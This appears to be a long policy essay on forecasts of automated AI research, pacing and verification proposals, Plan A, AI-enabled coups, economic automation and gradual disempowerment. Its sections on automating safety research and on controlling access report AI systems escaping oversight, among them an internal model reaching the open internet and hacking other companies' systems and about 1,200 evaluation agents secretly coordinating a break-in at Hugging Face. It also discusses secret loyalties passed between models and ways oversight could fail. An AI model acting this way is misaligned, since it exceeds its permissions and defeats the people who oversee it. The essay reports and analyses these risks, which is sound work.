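Kwa's version has no time horizons and no separate stage for research judgement. Let *f* be the share of AI research that AI can do, *L* the human research staff, *C* the computing power and *S* the efficiency of the methods, so that *C* × *S* measures how capable the best AI is. Then

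growth rate of *S* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ ÷ *S*^β.

People work only on what AI can't do, so when *f* is 90% there are ten times as many people for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ are below 1, so doubling the staff or the machines less than doubles the pace. Dividing by *S*^β represents discoveries becoming harder to find. The share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as *C* × *S* grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it.

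The last part of that curve takes most of the time. In the middle of Kwa's range, raising *f* from 50% to 73% takes a 17-fold increase in *C* × *S*, while raising it from 50% to 99% takes an increase of about 500,000-fold. Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026 computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, or 13-fold together. At that pace, the 500,000-fold increase would take 5.1 years. Automation then speeds up growth, while harder discoveries and a slower supply of chips after 2029 slow it down. The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032.

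Kwa made the model conservative on purpose, yet in most runs research output by 2035 is at least 300 times today's, even without full automation or superhuman judgement. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and Kwa could not test it against past data because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

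A good part of the gap between 2027 and 2032 comes from disagreement about how much AI research AI already does, so 2032 should not be read as METR's answer to the November forecast. Kwa assumed that AI did between a quarter and half of AI research in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. If the uplift is now 10x, as Cotra guesses, *f* is already 90%, and the same calculation, still at a 13-fold pace, reaches 99% in mid-2029. Kwa's later estimate of 2.5x gives 2031. Most of the rest of the gap comes from research judgement, which in the AI Futures Model comes to exceed people's and makes every experiment more valuable.

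### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo later in November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what happens when AI takes over AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly the same. Kokotajlo expects AI to learn to use these resources so much better that progress accelerates a great deal, and expects today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to learn something, to disappear in the process. Erdil accepts that such a feedback loop is possible, but finds too little evidence to be confident that it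 would produce many tenfold gains before fizzling out, enough to fit ten years of progress into about six months.

METR's report does not settle this, because Anthropic's stock of chips changed. Erdil's 2040 date for "full automation" looks harder to defend if it refers to AI research, since Kwa forecasts the automation of that research years earlier without any explosion. But the term seems to cover much more than research, including work that needs robots, so a date eight years after Kwa's is not strange.

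### How much else changes first

A SAR in 2027 would come close to Forethought's silent intelligence explosion, since firms would have had only about a year to adopt the models of late 2026. In the *AI 2027* scenario, as Lifland recounts in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, robots that build more robots come only in 2028, after superintelligence. But China steals the leading company's model earlier, once coding is nearly automated, and the American government becomes closely involved before the takeoff is over. Even on the fastest path, espionage and a change in who controls AI could come before AI research is fully automated.

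If AI research is automated in 2032, at least one American presidential election would come first, and AI would have five or six years to spread. For some of those years, AI would do 80 or 90% of AI research, with people still needed for the rest. Companies would by then be selling models far better than today's. Changes in ordinary firms, in how people get information, and in attack and defence would probably all be well under way by 2032. Kwa's model leaves out the economy, so it can't show whether these changes would speed up AI research, by paying for more chips, or slow it down, by provoking regulation.

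If Erdil's median forecast is right, nearly every other AI transformation could come before automated AI research. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. AI would then start doing some housework while people were still doing AI research, and a planner in the 2030s would face an economy and politics that AI had already changed.

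The two sides are closer on what to do than their dates suggest. In the earlier example with invented numbers, preparing to automate safety research was the better choice if AI research had more than a one-third chance of coming first, or more than about 10% if we accept the argument from leverage. Erdil's 20%, which counts only explosions before 2029, falls between these thresholds. Somebody who shares Erdil's doubts but accepts the leverage argument should therefore make the same choice as Kokotajlo.

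## What can be done if AI research is automated first

Forethought uses the term "silent intelligence explosion" for the path in which AI automates AI research before it changes much else. It considers this path unusually dangerous, because people would face the hardest problem without help that other AI changes might have brought, such as better ways to coordinate or reliable methods for automating safety work. But the path also makes priorities clearer. Safe superintelligent systems could take on whatever came next, so the main task now would be to make sure that the first ones are safe and have good aims.

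The two preparations that become more valuable if AI research is automated first, automating safety research and coordinating a slowdown, make each other more useful. AI can't do much safety research in a takeoff that lasts weeks, and a slowdown achieves little if nobody uses the extra time.

### Using AI to make AI safe

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI for more of their safety work as it improves. During the months when AI could do most research but people could still correct it, a company would move much of its AI labour from making models more capable to making them safe. Cotra sees a dilemma, because checking everything the AI does would slow the work down, but leaving it unchecked would give it the power to take over.

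Suppose a company has 200 people to review AI labour equal to 10,000 researchers, and each reviewer can keep up with the work of ten. Together they can review the work of only 2,000. The company must either leave the other 8,000 out of its safety work or trust them unchecked, and buying more AI labour only adds to the 8,000. A way of checking that doesn't need a person each time would help, but the company would need good reason to trust that too.

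The plan also assumes that AI becomes good at safety research before it becomes dangerous. There is some evidence for this. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance on an open problem in AI safety and two human researchers achieved 23%, with five to seven days each. However, that problem had a measure of success, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model will stay honest once it can fool its testers.

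Finally, the company must be willing to divert the labour to safety. In Greenblatt's formula, moving half the research staff, human or AI, and half the computing power for experiments to safety halves the speed of everything else. A company that did this alone during a takeoff would soon fall behind a rival that didn't, which is the main reason to prepare a slowdown that covers both companies.

### Preparations worth making in any case

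In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the option to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. No company or country wants to slow down first, and the signatories say nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once.

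Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress in August, checked the letter's reasoning. They found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. The claims that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is a good remedy, rest more on qualitative argument. They therefore looked for measures that people wouldn't regret if the danger turned out to be small. Such a measure should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid delaying the spread of existing AI, and bring benefits even if AI research is never automated. It also shouldn't penalise the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

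They define pacing as an "if-then" arrangement in which officials and companies agree in advance on thresholds, such as a rate of improvement between one model and the next. If a company crosses a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff from automated research to serving customers, building applications, or doing safety and defensive work. People who disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate can accept the same thresholds, since those who expect no acceleration expect never to reach them. AI might still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today.

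Many of their 23 recommendations concern finding out what is happening. For example, they want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. Current law leaves large gaps. Neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

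The hardest recommendation to carry out quickly is the one for verification, meaning ways to check what a rival's data centres are doing without learning its secrets. Fist and colleagues describe several approaches:

- Meters on the power supply can help to distinguish training, which tends to draw a lot of power in coordinated peaks, from the steadier business of answering users.
- Secure features inside the chips can report how their owner is using them.
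- Inspectors can re-run a small random sample of the work, on the same logic as a tax audit.
- A trusted AI can examine confidential records, answer only whether the owner broke the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

None of these is mature, and by some optimistic counts only about 50 people worldwide work on them. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry, shared test hardware, and a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others who cheat.

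Without such tools, they warn, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. An inspector can check whether a data centre is switched off far more easily than what it is computing. If governments wanted a deal before the tools were ready, they would have to rely on large-scale inspections, shutdowns and intelligence agencies. The recommendations are worthwhile whichever transformation comes first, but those needed for an international agreement are among the slowest.

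### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes, year by year, what a successful agreement might look like. In this scenario, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the two governments' intervention, it would have come in 2030. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, stress that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

The deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how it could. The two governments first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of data centres. Both countries move the chips they find to licensed sites, where each side's inspectors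 can install and guard monitoring equipment.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them for the most dangerous research it could, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That limits how long the deal can safely last. Arms agreements also tend to collapse (the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years), and better methods will eventually let people train dangerous AI on hardware too small to find.

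The two countries therefore keep developing AI, under a capability limit that they raise together. According to Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, they would decide what to allow mainly by making research transparent. Roughly, everyone can see anything that one AI researcher can see, and if one government dislikes an experiment, the two can discuss banning it. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the greatest human geniuses. They expect to be able to confine such AI in secure data centres even if its aims are bad, and they use it to work on alignment.

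The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare, so if work began in January 2027, it would be ready between January 2028 and January 2029. That is in time for a scenario in which superintelligence would otherwise come in 2030, but too late if AI automates AI research in 2027, as several of the same people forecast in November.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China has good reason to accept the deal because it would gain access to American research and time to catch up, but that Washington is most likely to reject those terms. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. This seems a more serious problem than the missing 1.5% of chips, because better inspection can't solve it. Timewell reports that the planners themselves give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening and think an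 all-out race is the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50%.

One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open research could lead somebody to an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controlling data centres pointless. This reader wanted to restrict the sharing of ideas instead. One of the planners replied that restricting speech would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader noted that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly run it.

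Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement, known as Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances by limiting the scale of training and certain kinds of research. People could keep using current AI. The planner who answered the readers conceded that Plan S might be better than Plan A. But Plan S also depends on verification, so it would not avoid the timing problem.

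### Slowing down before there is a deal

In November, Lifland and colleagues therefore called for reordering Plan A so that an industry-wide pause comes first, as soon as possible, and an international agreement follows. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that can do all AI research, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. China could probably also steal the method for training such an AI, and perhaps the model itself. AI Futures Project thinks the American government could, with little setup time, require its own companies to slow down.

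*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log how it uses its computing power, classify every job by whether it helps to make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Companies would then cap the share that goes to capability research, which is 64% in an illustrative disclosure. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

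As a rough check, Greenblatt's formula implies that cutting research's share of computing power from 64% to 15% would slow research to about half speed with the same labour. The cut leaves 23% of the original amount, and 0.23^0.45 is about 0.52. Research would go slower still if the cap also left the company with fewer AI assistants. But halving the speed only roughly doubles the time remaining, so if automated research were six months away when the cap began, the cap would delay it by about six months.

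Classifying the research is the weak point. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capability research precisely, and a better method for finding a model's faults may also make the model more useful. A company under pressure will tend to call such work safety research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His follow-up essay proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try 14 days in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much time such steps would gain.

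| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks for automated AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

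Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer of 14 days to driving towards a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous level, as he supposes, six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Lifland's simulation gives even shorter delays, presumably because the previous model keeps doing research during each wait. The group behind the simulation badly underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic in its forecasts, so the exact delays deserve little trust. The ranking of the measures seems more reliable, since it follows from how much research each one stops.

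### What the official deadlines allow

Laws take time to pass and more time to take effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before Congress with one Republican backer. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The table compares that delay with two arrival dates for automated AI research, July 2027 and July 2032.

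| Act becomes law | Main measures start | Arrival in July 2027 | Arrival in July 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | July 2028 | 1 year too late | 4 years to spare |
| January 2028 | July 2029 | 2 years too late | 3 years to spare |
| January 2031 | July 2032 | 5 years too late | Just in time |

The act would have had to become law in January 2026, before anyone had drafted it, to be working by July 2027. If the later arrival date is right, Congress could wait until after the next presidential election to pass it and still be in time.

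A slowdown changes the first of these results. If Larsen and Dean are right that their cap would gain a year, it would delay an arrival from July 2027 to July 2028, when the measures of an act passed in January 2027 would start. The 60–90-day waiting period would delay it only to September 2027. So on the fast path, the draft act is useful mainly in combination with earlier steps that companies take voluntarily or that the government orders under its existing powers.

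The White House has set much earlier dates. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, five months before an arrival in July. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 11 weeks. Auditors who started on 1 January and worked at that speed would finish in the second half of March, leaving about three months before July to act on their findings.

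These dates are early enough for both paths, but the commitments behind them are voluntary, and an audit of internal controls doesn't slow research. If automated AI research arrives in 2032, the January 2027 deadline matters much less than whether the companies and the next president keep the arrangement going. Some bills would make reporting mandatory. Fist and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models they use only internally.

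### Who controls the leading system

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The people who build AI could give it secret loyalties, which would go unnoticed until an army or ministry depended on it. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

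If AI research is automated first, exclusive access is probably the earliest of these dangers. Replacing an army with machines takes years of adoption, which has hardly begun on the silent path. But a company that automates its research can develop models far more capable than the ones it sells. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and freely downloadable models lag the best American ones by about eight months. If the leader began to progress four times as fast, it would make as much progress in eight months as it previously made in 32. The rest of society would have no comparable models to defend itself with, and might not know it needed them.

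Companies have used much smaller advantages to overturn governments. Fist and colleagues cite the United Fruit Company, which used lobbying and public relations to orchestrate a military coup in Guatemala in the 1950s. They call a similar risk from AI speculative but plausible.

Secret loyalties also become harder to find once AI does the research. If each model trains the next, it could pass on a hidden loyalty with few people in a position to notice, and a company that no longer needs its researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the most capable systems. These measures have to be arranged while the company still depends on people who might object.

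Slowing down under Plan A would make exclusive access nearly impossible because research would be open, but a pause that let one favoured company or a secret government project continue would make exclusive access more likely.

### Objections to pausing now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop building it if the company came to think it couldn't be done safely.

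The worry that China would catch up during a unilateral American pause is hard to dismiss. If the American lead is about eight months, a one-year pause would use up all of it, provided Chinese progress continued unchanged. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese progress would slow, because Chinese companies learn from American models and steal American methods, and would have less to copy. Lifland adds that a pause would show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China raced on regardless, American companies should resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead. These arguments make a short pause look reasonable, but a long one would still need China's agreement.

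This stems from a disagreement about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and writes little about needing other countries to achieve that. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress, even if AI helps with the safety research. A modest slowdown that preserves the American lead may be enough if Amodei is right. If Lifland is right, the United States could not slow down enough on its own without losing its lead, and the main purpose of a pause is to get an agreement with other countries.

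Another objection is that people do not yet understand the stakes. Governments may drop a pause that voters see no reason for, and a failed attempt could discredit the next one. Cotra's account of a conference panel in New York suggests that even well-informed people haven't thought the matter through. Seven of the ten panelists expected AI that could do everything humans can by 2030, and eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked how these forecasts fit together, they switched to a much weaker idea of AGI.

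Waiting for people to understand is a problem on the silent path because the evidence stays inside a few companies until very late. Astral Codex Ten responds with the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and follows whatever plausible plan is ready by then. This is a good argument for preparing, but it supports an immediate pause only if the crisis would come too late for anyone to act, as it might if AI automated research in 2027.

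People also mean different things by "too fast". Cotra finds that those who want to speed AI up tend to expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like that to take 35. Those who want to slow it down fear an upheaval within a few years or even months, and would like it to take perhaps ten years. So the two groups disagree largely about what will happen if nobody intervenes. The thresholds that Fist and colleagues propose would let both groups agree now on what to do in either case, but only if the government could detect in time that a threshold had been crossed.

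A pause would also delay benefits. Fist and colleagues mention faster growth and cures for diseases, and warn against slowing AI lightly. But people have hardly begun to use existing models for much of what they could do in medicine or business, and that work could continue during a pause in research. In Larsen and Dean's example, shifting computing power away from capability research raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Such a slowdown would spread AI through the economy faster, so superintelligence would be less likely to arrive in a world that AI had barely changed.

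## If the wider economy is transformed first

In the "turbocharged economy" that Forethought describes, AI systems take on steadily larger tasks and drive growth in many industries at once. Research speeds up in every field but still needs people, so an intelligence explosion begins only later.

The wider economy will be transformed first only if AI is very valuable in ordinary work and firms adopt it before AI research no longer needs people. The writers who have argued most strongly that AI will change the whole economy disagree about how long that will take.

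### The case for broad automation

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, makes the economic case. Ege Erdil, who does not expect full automation until about 2040, wrote it with Matthew Barnett in response to heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who expect most of AI's benefits to come from faster research. From 1988 to 2022, American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute only 0.4 percentage points of that, about a fifth, to private and public research. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

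Ordinary work is a much bigger target for automation than research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that a 1% increase in research raises it by roughly a fifth as much. If AI doubled the supply of labour while equipment stayed the same, output would rise by 52% (2^0.6 = 1.52). Doubling research would eventually add about 9%. Erdil and Barnett also consider a much more generous estimate, in which research accounts for all the growth that more labour and equipment can't explain. Doubling research would then add 23%, less than half the gain from doubling labour.

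Erdil and Barnett also argue that research jobs require more than abstract reasoning. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The others involve handling samples, running equipment or directing long studies. They expect that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do most ordinary jobs.

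Both arguments are stronger for medicine than for AI research. AI researchers work mostly at computers and don't handle tissue samples. An AI company can also use its models for its own research without finding a customer, even if that research adds little to national output.

Erdil and Barnett treat AI research separately, arguing that it needs computing power as well as ideas and that one can probably replace the other only to a limited extent. If AI research resembles American manufacturing in this respect, AI that improved itself on a fixed stock of chips would stall before it had become ten times as efficient. They also pointed out that partial automation had not yet dramatically sped up research. That was fair in 2025, but METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. This estimate doesn't settle the argument about computing power, because Anthropic's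 supply of chips was also growing.

### Reasons for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy broadly but slowly. They compare it to electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. In Narayanan's slides on the same argument, a large language model is a method, a code editor with AI built in is a product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. The last stage is adaptation, when people change how they do things to suit the technology. Better test scores are progress only at the first stage. In work where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do, because institutions and regulators limit how fast it can happen.

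They have also studied the gap between what an agent can do and what it does reliably. Suppose a job has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it finishes the job correctly only about 60% of the time. That may be impressive in a demonstration, but a firm would still have to pay somebody to check every result. In February 2026, their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, applied the argument to legal services and concluded that AI won't automatically make them cheaper. For example, a lawyer may draft a claim in minutes and still wait a year for a court date.

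*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from anything before it. That seems right, but it only challenges the word "normal" and doesn't refute the forecast of slow adoption.

The price of AI is a better reason to doubt that forecast. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price was falling 13-fold a year, and in October that planned computing capacity could run more AI agents than the United States has workers. American factories waited more than 30 years for cheap electricity, but firms will probably not have to wait for affordable AI labour. Any long delay would therefore have to come from reliability, law and the way firms organise work.

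### Adoption in late 2026

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, though only 16% used it daily. The Census Bureau figures count businesses, so a shop with three employees and a bank with 30,000 each count once, while Gallup's count employees, who may use a chatbot that their employer never bought.

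Frequent AI users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. For most of them, AI has sped up parts of the job but changed little else. The effect on profits is also limited. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

Programming shows where the gains get stuck. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. A release needs more than code. Somebody has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them and approve the result. Suppose that writing code used to take 36% of the time needed for a release and that AI made this part 2.8 times as fast. Releases would then come

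1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3 times as often,

which matches the 30%. Even if coding took no time at all, they would come only 1.56 times as often. (If some of the extra code was of little use, the real speed-up was smaller than 2.8, and coding must have taken more than 36% of the time to give the same result.) Downloads face a further limit, since people have only so much use for new software.

Bottlenecks like these can delay a transformation for years and then make it look sudden. A software firm that reorganises its reviewing and testing around AI can immediately use coding capacity it already has. Factories did something similar when they finally rebuilt around the electric motor. So the flat 37% shows only that most firms have yet to make such changes, not that AI will have little effect on profits.

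### How well AI agents work together

*The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay published by the DeepMind Institute in October, gives a different explanation for the small economic effect. Most tests compare one AI with one person, but customers buy from organisations. To replace a firm, AI has to outperform a group of people whose skills complement each other, which depends partly on how well AI agents coordinate.

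Their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), illustrates this with an imaginary economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers have the opposite scores, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at helping others work together. Firms need both skills. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores, which gives most weight to the weaker skill. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that matches the average person working alone has a competence of about 1.7, and adding copies doesn't raise it because they all have the same weaknesses.

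Everybody also has a coordination score, *c*, which determines how large a firm should be. Larger firms can divide up the work better, but their members have more colleagues to keep informed. Output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

The coders and writers have a *c* of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. At 0.90 the best size is 16 or 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. At 1 or higher there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows. Above 1, a single AI firm eventually takes over any large enough market. Improving coordination from 0.50 to 0.60 would hardly change the economy, but improving it from 0.95 to 1.05 could reorganise whole industries.

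Imas and colleagues then assume firms can run as many copies of an AI as they like, at a fixed cost per copy. The table gives wages as multiples of that cost.

| Best AI available | Coder's or writer's wage | Coordinator's wage | People with work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Equal to the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Better than anyone at coding and writing, average at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |

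Wages collapse even though nobody loses a job, because people's skills are no longer scarce. In the last row, coordinators earn more than specialists because highly skilled AI copies still need someone to organise them. If AI's own coordination score passes 1, coordinators lose that advantage, and some or all of them lose their jobs.

Lower prices would offset some of the fall in the second row. By the paper's formula, the AI firms' competition also cuts the price of goods in the main market by about a third. A coder who spent all their pay on those goods could buy about as much as before, and a coordinator about a fifth less. People would mainly find it harder to pay for things that AI had not made cheaper, such as housing.

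The model can also produce gradual or abrupt job losses. For these examples, Imas and colleagues assume that people will not work for less than it costs to run one AI copy. When people and AI work in the same firm, the firm replaces its specialists little by little as AI's skills improve. When they work in separate firms, people keep their jobs until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. All-AI firms then become cheaper, the human firms close, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once. This happens well before AI reaches the threshold of 1. The model does not measure time in months or years, so "at once" means after a small improvement in AI. Real firms with contracts and loyal customers could take years to close.

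Existing agents seem far from that threshold. In studies that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of AI agents failed at 41–87% of tasks, and adding agents to jobs with a fixed sequence of steps made performance 39–70% worse. 凤凰网's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, adds that the output of AI teams grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce about three to five times as much. For large firms in the model, this power equals *c*, so real AI teams coordinate worse than the imaginary coders.

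An incident in July 2026 suggests that agents may have more of this ability than such tests show. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were supposed to have no contact with each other, but they improvised a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and organised a 700-agent break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned work, but it was still a large joint effort that nobody had asked for.

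Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. The early evidence is mixed. According to 凤凰网, entry-level employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 7.7–19%, more than starting pay, which has fallen by 4.2%.

### How large the change could be by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, sets out three scenarios for the American economy. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The economy grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The median American's expectations fit the middle scenario, where AI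 raises GDP by 8% and reduces cognitive employment by 4%.

Even the extreme scenario need not make workers poorer as a group. If their share of income falls from 60% to 45%, their total income stays the same as long as the economy grows by a third, which takes a little over two years at 15% a year. But the unemployed would still suffer large losses, and workers would have a smaller share of a richer economy.

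### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a shrinking role for human work could eventually cause people to lose control over their future, even if no AI ever tries to take it. It starts by observing that economies and governments mostly give people at least some of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly, less obviously, because institutions can't function without them. Firms need workers, and the wages they pay give people money to spend. Even a dictator needs guards who will follow orders, and governments in general need taxpayers, soldiers, officials, and citizens who obey most laws without force.

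That need has given governments a practical reason to treat people well. A country that wants a productive workforce has to educate it, and education helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations. By contrast, governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

Competition could remove the need for people through many separate decisions. A firm that replaces workers with cheaper AI takes customers from one that doesn't, so managers may automate even if they dislike the result. As wages shrink, the government gets more of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, and spending on schools and health does less to raise revenue. Automated police and armies also make the government less vulnerable to protest and to soldiers who refuse orders.

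People might not see any of these steps as a defeat. Growth may be high, crime low and public services excellent, and elections may continue. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified path, wages even rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. People would notice their weakness when the government or the largest firms refused them something and they had nothing left to withhold in return. In the worst case, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

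There may be no single event for opponents to resist, as there would be in a sudden seizure of power. This outcome could also occur even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so, according to Kulveit and colleagues, making individual systems obedient is not enough to prevent it.

### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that voters will see what is happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economy, politics and culture influence each other. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that held back could also fall behind others that did not. These points show that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. Tobacco companies eventually lost many of their political battles, and people would have the most influence early on, when they would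 already be feeling the changes at work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also questions the assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could bring to power a government that restricts AI, or leave too few customers to pay for the next data centre. Such an interruption might come too late or not last, but an account in which AI disrupts every institution should allow for the possibility that this disruption also interrupts AI progress.

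Governments could also tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve the economic problem but create a political one, because people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The comparison with oil states only partly supports this. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. That suggests strong institutions can survive the change if people build them beforehand. Owning shares in AI companies might also protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting out with most of the wealth.

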